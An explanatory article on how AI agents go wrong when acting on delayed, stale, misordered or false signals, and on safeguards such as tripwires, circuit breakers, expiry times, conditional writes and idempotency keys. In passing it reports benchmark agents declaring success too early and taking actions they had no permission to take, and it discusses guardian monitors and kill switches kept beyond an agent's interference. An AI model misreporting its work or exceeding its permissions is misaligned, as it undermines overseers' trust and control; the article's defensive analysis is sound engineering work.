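# Circuit breakers and automatic protective actions in AI agents that act on delayed or false signals

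## Agents, signals and protective actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can restart a server, send money, delete a file or lock someone out of an account, often without anyone checking the action first. The agent bases its choices on *signals*, which are anything it treats as evidence about the world, such as sensor readings, log lines, results from its tools, and messages from people or other programs. Signals can arrive late or in the wrong order, or be false because a sensor broke or an attacker planted them, so an agent can do harm even when its reasoning is sound.

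Engineers limit the harm with *protective actions*, which are steps that software takes automatically to prevent or contain damage, such as halting an agent, blocking an account or reverting a change. A protective action also relies on a signal, so it can misfire if that signal is delayed or false.

At a hypothetical company that processes card payments, an operations agent monitors the payment service around the clock, reading response times, error rates, log lines and fraud warnings. The agent can restart the service, revert a release (put the previous version of the software back), block a customer's account, or move traffic to a second data centre. Microsoft documents a similar agent for its Azure cloud that restarts and scales services. It runs either in Review mode, where a person approves each action, or in Autonomous mode, where it acts by itself. Microsoft argues for handing over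 this work on the grounds that an engineer may need five minutes to find a fault and another ten to click through the repair.

Such agents are useful but still rather unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the best score, 65%, on *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 20 human-made tasks in site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). Agents commonly failed by making repairs that did not last, declaring success too early, or taking actions they had no permission to take. On *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where faults overlap and reach the agent through noisy alerts, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located faults, but as the load grew they rarely repaired them in time.

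### The agent loop and the age of a signal

These agents observe, reason and act in a loop. Yao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the form that became standard for language models. The model writes a thought, issues an action, and receives the result as an observation, which the software adds to the model's input before the next thought. Only the actions change the outside world. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal agents, attributes the strength of this design to self-correction, because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation feeds into the next thought and can redirect the work without outside help. If the payment agent restarts the service and the error rate stays high, the agent can try something else.

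But the correction only comes with the next observation. Until then the agent works from a picture of the world that is getting older. The monitoring system needs time to collect and report a reading, the model needs time to reason, and the action needs time to take hold:

age of the signal when the action takes effect = reporting delay + reasoning time + execution time

No term in that sum is ever zero, and which one is largest varies a lot. In a demonstration from Microsoft, a script puts a slow version of a web application into production at 0:30. By 1:00, responses take about 1,500 milliseconds, against a normal 50. An alert about the version change fires at about 5:00, the agent restores the old version at about 5:04, and the service is healthy again at about 5:30. The *detection delay*, the time from the start of a harmful course of action to the moment a safeguard reacts, was thus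 about four and a half minutes. The agent accounted for only about four seconds of that, so a faster model would have made almost no difference.

When the agent in that demonstration receives an alert, it queries the current response time, compares it with a stored baseline, and reverts only if the service has become more than 20% slower. This is sensible because the decision to revert relies on a fresh measurement as well as the old alert. However, the baseline may also be out of date, for example if it was recorded in a week with less traffic.

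In other cases, the delay comes from the agent's own reasoning. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had language models play three simple games that move on at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished reasoning. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments a model generates, so that hardware speed would not affect the results. Agents that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, and 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. One of them, playing Snake, steered into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. Agents that answered within every step kept their scores as the pace rose, but their scores fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

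In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) attribute what they call the "stale state problem" to training, because models usually learn in environments that wait for them. A signal is *stale* if it was true when the agent observed it but is no longer true when the agent acts. A small model trained this way lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. Part of their remedy is to give the model new observations while it is still reasoning. For a model that had already practised in real time, this raised the score on familiar Snake tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 at the slowest pace in the comparison, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at the fastest. The new observations helped mainly when the model had time to use them. These are toy games, and a payment service normally changes far more slowly than a Snake board, so the figures don't indicate how often operations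 agents go wrong. They do show that the basic agent loop has no built-in protection against changes that happen between observing and acting.

### Protection by an agent and protection against one

When the payment agent reverts a faulty release or blocks a thief's account, it provides protection *by* an agent. Protection *against* an agent is needed if the same agent misreads a log and starts blocking hundreds of honest customers. The company could set a limit in advance, so that after twenty blocks in an hour other software refuses any more and calls an engineer. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer, puts such controls in an interceptor between the agent and the machine. Every powerful action has to pass through the interceptor before it executes.

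An agent's protective actions should be distinguished from the circuit breaker that limits the agent, because the two can conflict. In a real wave of fraud, the agent may need to block thirty accounts in an hour. A limit based on a simple count treats thirty correct blocks the same as thirty mistaken ones, so it would halt the agent in the middle of the work the company bought it for.

One agent can serve as a safeguard against another. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes "guardian agents" that run beside the main agent and check its actions against fixed rules or look for anomalies in its activity, so that oversight does not depend on the main agent's reports about itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same independence in all continuous monitoring of agents. A guardian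 agent protects the company against the main agent, but it is also an agent and can misread its own signals.

### Tripwires, safe states and switches

A *tripwire* is a condition that, once met, sets off a protective action or an alert. "Error rate above 5% for two minutes" would be one for the payment service. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, work with robots that share a kitchen with a person, and their version is exact enough to be worth taking apart. With each movement it orders, the agent also writes a small program, w, that runs while the robot moves:

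(new memory, verdict) = w(observation, memory)

The tripwire's observation contains camera images, depth measurements and the robot's position. Its memory holds results from earlier checks, so it can detect that someone is approaching, which a single image cannot show. The verdict is either "false", which lets the robot continue, or a reason for stopping, such as a person 0.6 metres away and getting closer. When the tripwire fires, the software stops the robot before waking the agent. On the real robot, a check took 0.24 seconds on average and an agent turn took 4.3 seconds, so waiting for the agent would put anyone in the robot's path at much greater risk. A tripwire can be quick and fairly crude because it does not have to work out what to do next.

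When stopped, the robot holds still, which for a robot arm is usually a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can be left without further harm. In one episode, though, a person comes past with a mop, and the agent has to back the robot out of the way. The payment service is a harder case, because if a safeguard freezes the agent after it has shut down the old version and before it has started the new one, nobody can pay. A safe state there would be something like "all traffic on the last version that worked", and some part of the system has to put the service into that state.

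When a safeguard breaks, it *fails open* if it lets actions through and *fails closed* if it blocks them. The kitchen tripwires fail closed. When a check crashes, runs over its time limit or returns a malformed answer, the software stops the robot and reports the error to the agent. That is plainly right when a human hand is near the robot, but it would be less obvious for the payment agent. Suppose the database that counts its actions goes down in the same outage the agent is trying to end. Failing closed would block a restart that might fix the outage, and failing open would leave a confused agent with no limit on how many actions it takes.

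A *circuit breaker* is a control that monitors a stream of actions, blocks it when a limit is crossed, and has a rule for letting it resume. A bare tripwire has no rule for resuming. A *kill switch* lets a person shut an agent down. Casper and colleagues want developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot interfere with them.

### Where "circuit breaker" comes from

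An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when more flows than the equipment can safely carry, and unlike a fuse, it can be reset. Michael Nygard applied the idea to software in his book *Release It!* (2007), and Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits him with making it popular. Nygard was concerned with one program calling another across a network. If the other program hangs, its callers wait until they run out of resources and fail too, and the failure spreads. A software breaker wraps the call and counts failures. Once the count reaches a threshold (five in Fowler's sample code), the breaker returns an error immediately instead of making the call, so callers don't have to wait and the failing server gets less load. Someone has to reset a breaker in a building, but a software breaker can try the call again after a pause and resume if it works.

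*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with large groups of interacting agents, extends the idea to whole markets. It proposes breakers that slow or halt agents when, for instance, transactions between them suddenly multiply, and that allow full operation again only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. The trigger is the part of Nygard's version that carries over least well. His breaker trips when calls fail, so it would not stop an agent that blocks four hundred accounts by mistake, because each of those calls succeeds.

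*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) also uses the term "circuit breakers", but for a training method that interrupts harmful output by rerouting a model's harmful internal representations. This method works inside the model, unlike a control on an agent's actions.

### False trips and missed trips

A *false trip* is a protective action that fires when nothing was wrong. For example, the payment agent can revert a healthy release because a monitoring probe has broken, or the hourly limit on blocked customers can stop the agent during a real fraud wave. A *missed trip* occurs when a protective action does not fire although the situation requires it. For example, a bad release can stay up because the few customers whose payments all fail barely affect the average response time, or a malfunctioning agent can block nineteen honest customers every hour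 without reaching the limit of twenty.

Reducing one error tends to raise the other, and a little probability makes the reason plain. Let x be the response time the agent reads, and let it revert the release whenever x is above a threshold θ. Then:

false-trip rate = P(x > θ, given a healthy release)

missed-trip rate = P(x ≤ θ, given a faulty release)

With a higher θ, fewer healthy releases exceed the threshold, but more faulty ones stay below it. A lower θ has the opposite effect. If healthy and faulty readings never overlapped, a threshold between them would avoid both errors. Microsoft's demonstration comes close to this, with readings of 50 milliseconds for the healthy release and 1,500 for the faulty one, and the 20% rule sets the threshold at 60. Real faults can be much closer to normal. For example, a busy evening might push a healthy service to 65 milliseconds, while a bad release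 on a quiet night runs at 58. The 20% rule would misjudge both, and no other single threshold would get both right. The agent needs a better signal, perhaps one that takes traffic into account.

Chen and colleagues measured something close to this trade-off with a robot operating near a person. Contact with the person roughly corresponds to a missed trip, and an unfinished task to a false one. With a fixed, cautious tripwire that held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres, the robot avoided contact in 86.0% of episodes but succeeded in only 16.1%. When the agent could rewrite the tripwire as the scene changed, the robot avoided contact in 81.3% of episodes and succeeded in 38.7%. The success rate more than doubled with a small loss of safety, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a collision would be.

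For a given check, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, but a check that fits the moment better can reduce both. A tripwire that the agent wrote on its first turn and never changed did worse on both safety (61.3%) and success (33.3%), and was no safer than having no tripwires. The simulation paused while the models computed, which inflates all of its figures. In trials on a real robot, where nothing paused and a person interfered, the agent with tripwires succeeded in 25 of 40, compared with 5 for the agent without them.

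A safeguard that blocks everything never misses a harmful action, but the design goals of *AgentWall* state that such a system "is not useful". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, says that stricter runtime safeguards reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless unusual cases. It therefore favours rules that tighten under uncertainty or suspected attack. That seems right, but the suspicion of an attack is also a signal, and an attacker who can fake it can trip the safeguard at will.

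## Stale information: when the world changes between check and action

An agent can check a fact correctly and still do harm if the fact changes before the action takes effect. Programmers call this problem *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU, and it is much older than language models. On a Unix system, for example, a privileged program might check that a user is allowed to open a file, then open the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker could make the name point to a different file, and the program would open that one instead. An ordinary program leaves an attacker very little time to do this, but a language model may reason for ten seconds or more between checking and acting.

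Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an exact condition for browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. The sequence runs as follows:

1. At check time, the agent captures the page in some state, s_check.
2. The model reasons about what it saw and chooses an action, a, such as a click at a certain position.
3. Meanwhile the page moves on to another state, s_use.
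4. At use time, the software carries out a on the page as it now is.

Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_check ≠ s_use and Bind(a, s_check) ≠ Bind(a, s_use)

Pages change constantly, and most changes are harmless because they leave the agent's button where it was. A change causes problems when it makes the same action affect something else. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click, so an agent's click can open the advertisement. The payment agent would have the same problem if it decided to restart "the second server in the list" and the list re-sorted before it acted.

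### Three kinds of change, and ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues distinguish changes to layout, to data and to expiring state. The Forbes advertisement is a layout change. In a data change, the button stays in place but its effect changes, as when a ticket goes from $500 to $700 and the user had set a limit of $600. Expiring state includes one-time passwords, which can lapse while the agent is finding where to type them. An expired password rarely causes a wrong action, but an agent that keeps requesting new ones and entering them too late can get locked out of the site.

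Researchers built nine test pages that changed on a fixed schedule and added five tasks on real sites such as eBay, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets. They tested ten popular open-source agents on them. Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) passed the five layout cases but failed the remaining nine.

The three did better on layout because they point to an element by its identity in the page's code, while agents that imitate a person click at screen coordinates. The three can still find a button that has moved, and if the button is gone, the action usually just fails. An agent called Midscene, which reads the page's code but clicks at coordinates, also failed the layout cases. Pointing to an element by its identity doesn't help when the price changes but the button stays in place.

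These failures show that agents don't notice changes, but not how often changes happen, because the test pages were set to change during the gap. In two of the real-site tasks, the agent must report the current price of Apple stock or Bitcoin, and it fails if the page has a newer price by the time it replies. Those prices update every few seconds, so any agent that takes ten seconds to answer will fail, though the error is usually harmless.

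### How likely a change is

A small calculation gives a feel for the risk. Suppose a price changes once a minute on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one change during a delay of d seconds is

P(change) = 1 − exp(−d/60)

where exp(−d/60) is the chance that nothing changes. With ten seconds of planning, the price changes about 15% of the time. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it changes about 0.17% of the time.

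Not every price change matters. If only one in five takes the price past the user's limit, such changes come every five minutes on average, and the risk during ten seconds of planning falls to 3.3%. A short delay makes a single purchase fairly safe, but the risk grows with the number of purchases. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases with a delay of only 0.1 seconds each, there is an 81% chance that the price changes during at least one of those delays.

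The formula also assumes that changes occur independently of each other and of the agent. In practice, changes cluster, and an operations agent does most of its work during outages, when many things are changing at once. An attacker will also time changes deliberately.

### Validating the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose checking the page for changes immediately before the agent acts. Browsers can notify a script whenever a page's structure, text or dimensions change. The proposed validator starts collecting these notices when the agent captures the page. If it has received none by the time of the check, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

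They tested the validator on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed every case. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run failed. The agent failed all 14 cases without the validator and none with it. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. This is unsurprising, since a warning does not shorten the gap between check and action or let the agent check the page again. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

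A score of zero failures here means only that the agent took no wrong action. The agent may still have left tasks unfinished. For example, if a one-time password expires while the agent is planning, the software cancels the attempt to use it, but the password stays expired.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the agent's last check of the page and its click. Jiang and colleagues tried to change the page during that gap. If planning is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 15 seconds, an attacker who has to pick one moment in advance succeeds at most 0.13/5 = 2.6% of the time. They succeeded less often than that, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random moment in the range. That rate is low for a single visit, but an attack on a site that thousands of agents visit every day might still succeed regularly.

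False trips are probably the bigger problem in everyday use. The validator ignores cosmetic changes such as background colours, but a refreshed advertisement can still stop the agent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't give a rate, and the formula above suggests it could be high. On a page that changes every five seconds on average, as a live price page might, the chance of ten seconds without a change is exp(−2), or about 14%, so the validator would cancel roughly six actions out of seven.

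### Gaps between tool calls

The browser tests concern a gap between check and action within a single step. The gap is longer when an agent reads something with one tool and acts on it with another, for instance when it finds a free slot in a calendar and then books it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this longer gap in *Mind the Gap*, starting with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. They removed the tasks about planted instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, then checked the remaining 66 by hand for cases where a later call assumes that something an earlier call read is unchanged. They found such a dependency in 56.

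That number measures how common the pattern is, but not how often it leads to harm, because nobody changed the calendar between the two calls.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences, all with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage "check first, then act" plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor compared the agent's sequence of calls with a list of risky tool pairs, which GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the plans the agent actually produced.
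- Fusing a risky pair into one tool, so that the second call follows the first without the model thinking in between, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They measured this in the Slack environment only.

With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the vulnerabilities the monitor could detect, since a monitor that catches 14% of those 55 would flag about 12% of all the tasks.

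Fusing the tools is the strongest of the three. Like the page validator, it works because the slow model no longer runs between the check and the action. But the model also no longer receives the result of the first call before the second one runs, so any decision it would have made at that point has to be built into the fused tool as a fixed rule.

There is still little research on this problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by the security mechanism they study and found only two on time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). The survey also cites Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which in versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had answered the dialog that asks whether to trust the project. The order is slightly different in this case, because the action came before the check was complete,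 but the software still treated two separate steps as one.

### Do agents notice that time has passed?

An agent can't do much about a ten-second gap, but when hours or days pass between two messages, it should recognise that its information may be old and check again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a dataset of 76 scenarios ranging from airline baggage rules, which seldom change, to stock order books, which change by the second. They produced 1,864 conversations from these scenarios, in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer. Each conversation has three versions with different elapsed times. These are around three minutes, three days and three months for the baggage rules, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the order book.

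At least five people judged each version and said whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. Of the 5,592 versions, the researchers kept the 3,016 on which the judges leaned clearly one way. They scored each model by averaging two rates:

score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases where it checked + share of "answer directly" cases where it answered)

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, while guessing or checking every time would score 50%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. That is poor, given that the hard cases, where people disagreed, had already been removed.

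The timestamps mostly made the models more cautious, so they checked more often whether or not a check was needed. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, regardless of how much time had passed, as though they were using the number of turns to estimate it. In the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning is visible, fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to improve this. A one-line reminder to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing. A longer prompt with example rules substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the other models. Stating the elapsed time ("2 minutes passed") added at most about four points. Further training on the human judgements produced large gains in all five open models they trained, on scenarios not seen in training. None of the five had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear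 how much a frontier model would gain.

The models in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier. Two later tests examine newer models on related tasks, though neither repeats TicToc. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and returns on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The agents, which included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, had a clock tool and used it reliably. They often noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, but many still told the user to fast for the appointment.

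When the software gave the model today's date and the appointment's date, and also stated that the appointment date had passed, this error disappeared. In TicToc, stating the elapsed time hardly helped. The difference is probably that software can work out whether an appointment date has passed, whereas a model told that two minutes have passed must still judge how fast a baggage rule or a share price goes out of date. Even in the appointment test, models that stopped treating the check-up as upcoming often assumed that the user had attended it, which nothing in the record supported.

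The strongest recent agents do better but are still not dependable. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements, such as running a device for a set period or cancelling a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on ten tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on eight, with either Astra or Sol as its model. Part of the difficulty may be inherent in how these systems work. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model receives tokens and has no direct access to elapsed time.

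### Outdated memories

Many agents also store facts from earlier conversations, and these can go stale without any timestamp showing it. Suppose a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the answer to "how should I commute this week?" In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such scenarios and placed the two remarks in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in total. In one, they asked directly whether the old fact still holds. In another, they took the old fact for granted ("since the user cycles every day, write a maintenance plan"). In the last, they just requested help that depends on the current situation.

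The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. Its results vary enormously with the form of the question:

| Form of the question | New remark concerns the same fact (e.g. a new address) | Change follows only indirectly (e.g. injury, so no cycling) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Needs the current fact, without mentioning it | 71% | 55% |

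The middle row is the worrying one for an operations agent, because people often include assumptions in their instructions. If an engineer writes "since payments run on server 4, restart it", and the agent has a record that payments moved last week, the agent may well detect the error and still restart server 4.

Add-on memory systems mostly didn't help. The best existing one, LightMem, retrieved the new fact for 77.5% of the questions in the first two forms. But of the old entries it recalled when new evidence came in, it flagged only 3.3% for an update. The old and new facts both stayed in memory, and the model often used the old one.

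Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, addresses this when it stores a new fact. It searches for older memories that the fact might affect, even indirectly, and marks each as still valid, replaced, stale or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mainly through gains on the first two forms of question. On the third, which is closest to ordinary use, the prototype scored only 32% and 43%. The same team designed the test and the prototype, so the overall score may somewhat overstate how well the prototype works.

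### Expiry times

Models are unreliable at judging how old information is, so it makes sense to have ordinary code check it. With an *expiry time*, each observation is stored with the time it was made and a maximum age, and the software blocks any action that relies on an observation past that age. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) study how to feed elapsed time into a model, but still recommend plain code for simple checks like this.

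The formula for price changes also indicates how long an observation should last. If p is the highest acceptable chance that the price has changed, the maximum age is

d = −60 × ln(1 − p)

This gives about 3.1 seconds for p = 5% and about 0.6 seconds for p = 1%. If a model plans for ten seconds, every observation would expire under either limit before the agent could use it. Expiry times therefore suit facts that change slowly compared with the agent's planning time. The stored baseline in Microsoft's demonstration, which records the normal response time, would suit an expiry time of perhaps a few days.

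Checks for stale data depend on accurate timestamps. If a monitoring tool returns a cached reading and stamps it with the current time, a five-minute-old value looks new. Stamping readings when they arrive can also make old values look new, because messages can be late or out of order. In Siavoshian and colleagues' experiment, a small model chose the right action in 93% of cases when the software gave it the correct elapsed time, 55% when it got no elapsed time, and 33% when it got the wrong one.

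An expiry time only limits the age of an observation. If a customer settles a disputed payment one second after the agent checks it, a thirty-second limit will still let the agent block the account.

### Re-reading and version checks

An agent can read the fact again just before acting, so that the gap between check and action no longer includes the model's planning time. But if the second reading and the action are separate operations, the fact can still change between them. Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 involved a stale check of this kind, in automation that used no language model.

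A *version check* closes the gap if the outside system supports it. Suppose the payment agent reads version 17 of a customer's record. The software then sends the command "block this account if the record is still at version 17", and the database makes the comparison and the change in one indivisible step. If another program has altered the record in the meantime, the account isn't blocked and the agent has to read the record again. Engineers call this a *conditional write*. Web servers can offer it through the If-Match header, and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and Amazon's DynamoDB database have their own forms.

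In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared such checks on a real PostgreSQL database. They used sixteen operations of the kind an infrastructure agent performs, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or revoking someone's access. In each trial, a second program changed something just before the agent's write. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit record, were harmless.

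Re-reading and then writing separately did no better than writing blindly. Both produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials. Five of the eleven test conditions contained a harmful change, so it seems that every one of them got through. That is the worst case, because the experiment forced the change into the gap, and in ordinary use a short gap would usually be quiet. Three kinds of conditional write let no unsafe change through, but they differed greatly in how much legitimate work they stopped:

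| Condition attached to the write | Harmless changes that blocked it | Trials that ended safely with the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record's version has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The version check blocks the agent whenever anything in the record changes, relevant or not. In the payment example, a new postal address would stop the agent from blocking a thief. Any check that relies on a version number has this weakness, because the number shows that the record changed but not what changed. The 80% figure comes from the experiment's mix of changes and would be lower for records that people rarely edit.

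Checking the facts themselves ("block this account if the fraud warning is still open") avoids this, but someone has to list the right facts. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. Conditions are especially hard to enforce when they concern other records or another company's service, because the database can only compare what it holds at the moment of the write. A person's approval can also go stale if it is stored in a different system from the record it applies to.

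The version number has to come from the software that read the record. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions across three small models led to unsafe writes. One of them, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number than it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. If it wrote 18 when it had seen 17, and another program then made a harmful change that brought the record to 18, the check passed. When the check used the number the software had recorded, there were no unsafe writes under the same conditions.

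### When there is no conditional write

Many of the systems that agents use, including ordinary web pages, offer nothing like this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as the identity and position of the button, or briefly freeze part of a page while the click goes through. Browsers currently have no general mechanism for either.

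Sometimes the agent can include the condition in the action. A stockbroker will normally accept an order to buy at no more than a given price, which protects the agent if the price rises before it acts. A shop's "Buy now" button has no such limit. The agent's software can also lock a record so that nobody else changes it, but if a model then takes ten seconds to respond, everyone else has to wait. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, competing programs gave up waiting after a quarter of a second.

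Where none of this is available, it is usually best to let the model plan first, then have fast, simple code re-read the important facts and act at once. For the price that changes once a minute, this cuts the risk per purchase from around 15% to a fraction of one percent. The risk never reaches zero, so an agent that acts often will sometimes act on a fact that has just changed, and it needs a way to detect and correct these errors afterwards.

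## Late, misordered, missing and repeated messages

An agent often learns about a change from a message instead of checking for itself. Suppose the payment service crashes at 14:00:00 and recovers without help five seconds later. A monitoring program sends "service failed" and then "service recovered", but a congested server delays the failure message until 14:00:09, three seconds after the recovery message arrives. The payment agent assumes the last message to arrive describes the current state, so it restarts a healthy service and interrupts every payment in progress. Both messages were accurate when sent, and a thirty-second expiry time would not have blocked the failure message because it took only nine seconds to arrive.

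### Order of arrival and order of occurrence

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out what computers that communicate by messages can know about the order of events. He defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b, without using clocks at all:

1. If a and b occur in the same process (one running program) and a comes first, then a → b.
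2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. This means that no chain of messages connects them, so neither could have influenced the other, even if they occurred minutes apart.

In the example, one monitoring program sent both messages, so the failure message happened before the recovery message. But the definition only requires that each message be sent before it is received, so the agent can receive the two in either order. If separate monitors in two data centres had sent the messages without contacting each other, the messages would be concurrent, and the agent couldn't tell from them alone which was newer.

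Lamport also showed how to number events consistently with this relation. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and attaches the current value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number. If a → b, then a has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, because the event with the lower number may be concurrent with the other. The numbering also doesn't account for anything that happens outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request can get the lower number because the computers have no record of the phone call.

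### Why clocks don't settle it

Timestamps seem to be the obvious solution, but clocks on different machines never agree exactly. Lamport proved a limit on how far apart they can get if the machines regularly correct each other's clocks:

largest difference ≈ d × (2κτ + ξ)

Here κ is the rate at which a clock drifts, τ is the longest time between correcting messages, ξ is the unpredictable part of a message's delay, and d is the largest number of links between two machines. Lamport puts κ at about one millionth for ordinary crystal clocks. With a correcting message every minute, an unpredictable delay of up to 0.05 seconds and two links, the clocks can differ by about 0.1 seconds. Almost all of that difference comes from ξ, so better crystals would hardly help. Timestamps from these machines could order a crash and a recovery five seconds apart, but not two events 0.05 seconds apart.

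Modern data centres can keep clocks much closer than this, but only while nothing goes wrong. Kleppmann (2016) points out in *How to do distributed locking* that the system time many programs read can jump by minutes in either direction when an administrator or a time server corrects it. Lamport's proof assumes that nobody ever sets a clock back.

### Putting messages back in order

*Sequence numbers* are the simplest remedy. If the monitor numbers the failure message 41 and the recovery message 42, the agent's software can discard 41 when it arrives after 42. Discarding late messages adds no delay, but it only works when each message replaces the previous ones, as status reports do. Deposits and withdrawals don't replace earlier ones, so none can be discarded. If 43 arrives and 42 is missing, the software has to hold 43 until the sender supplies 42, and there is no limit on how long that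 may take.

Sequence numbers also order messages from only one sender. To order messages from several senders, Lamport's method has each process wait before acting on a command until it has heard of all commands with earlier timestamps from the other processes. All the processes then follow the same order, but they can go only as fast as the slowest machine, and if one machine fails, they all stop.

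Another option is to hold every message for a fixed time, then process the messages in timestamp order. Suppose two messages leave g seconds apart, their delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of m seconds, and the software holds each for w seconds. If the clocks agree, then

P(wrong order) = ½ × exp(−(g + w)/m)

For messages five seconds apart with an average delay of two seconds, the formula gives about 4% without a waiting period and about 0.03% with a wait of ten seconds. However, the wait also delays the agent's response to every real failure by ten seconds. That would matter little in Microsoft's demonstration, where the alert took more than four minutes, but it could be too long when a thief is emptying an account. The formula also underestimates how often long delays occur. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held packets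 for about 90 seconds, which is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. A waiting period long enough to cover that would delay every response by a minute and a half.

When the agent receives a "service failed" message, asking the service for its current state is often better than acting on the message directly. The order of the messages then no longer matters, and the delay is one exchange with the service, usually a fraction of a second. The state can still change after the service answers, a problem that version checks address. The agent also loses some history by relying only on the current state, so a service that crashes and recovers every minute may look healthy each time the agent asks. If the service doesn't answer, the agent has to decide how to interpret that.

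### What a timeout can show

A *timeout* is a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. When it runs out, the other machine may have crashed or may just be slow, or the network may have delayed the request or the reply. Lamport observed that without physical time, a program cannot tell a failed process from one that is pausing. With a clock, it can notice that it has waited unusually long, but Kleppmann calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong". He notes that programs sometimes stop for several minutes to reclaim unused memory, then continue as though no time had passed.

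With a longer timeout, the agent mistakes fewer slow machines for crashed ones, but it responds to real crashes later by the added time. A longer timeout also doesn't help when a reply is lost. If the payment agent sends a merchant $500 and the bank's receipt never arrives, the agent can't tell whether the network lost the payment order or the receipt.

Suppose the network loses 1% of orders and 1% of receipts. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 orders never reach the bank, and the bank makes another 99 payments whose receipts are lost, so the agent sees 199 timeouts. If it retries each of them once, it pays nearly a hundred merchants twice, but if it never retries, a hundred merchants don't get paid. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes lost orders from lost receipts.

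### Idempotency keys

An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. An *idempotency key* gives a payment this property:

1. Before sending the order, the agent's software creates a unique key for the payment and stores it.
2. The software sends the key with the order.
3. If the bank has not seen the key before, it records the key and makes the payment in one indivisible step.
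4. If no receipt arrives, the software sends the same order with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.

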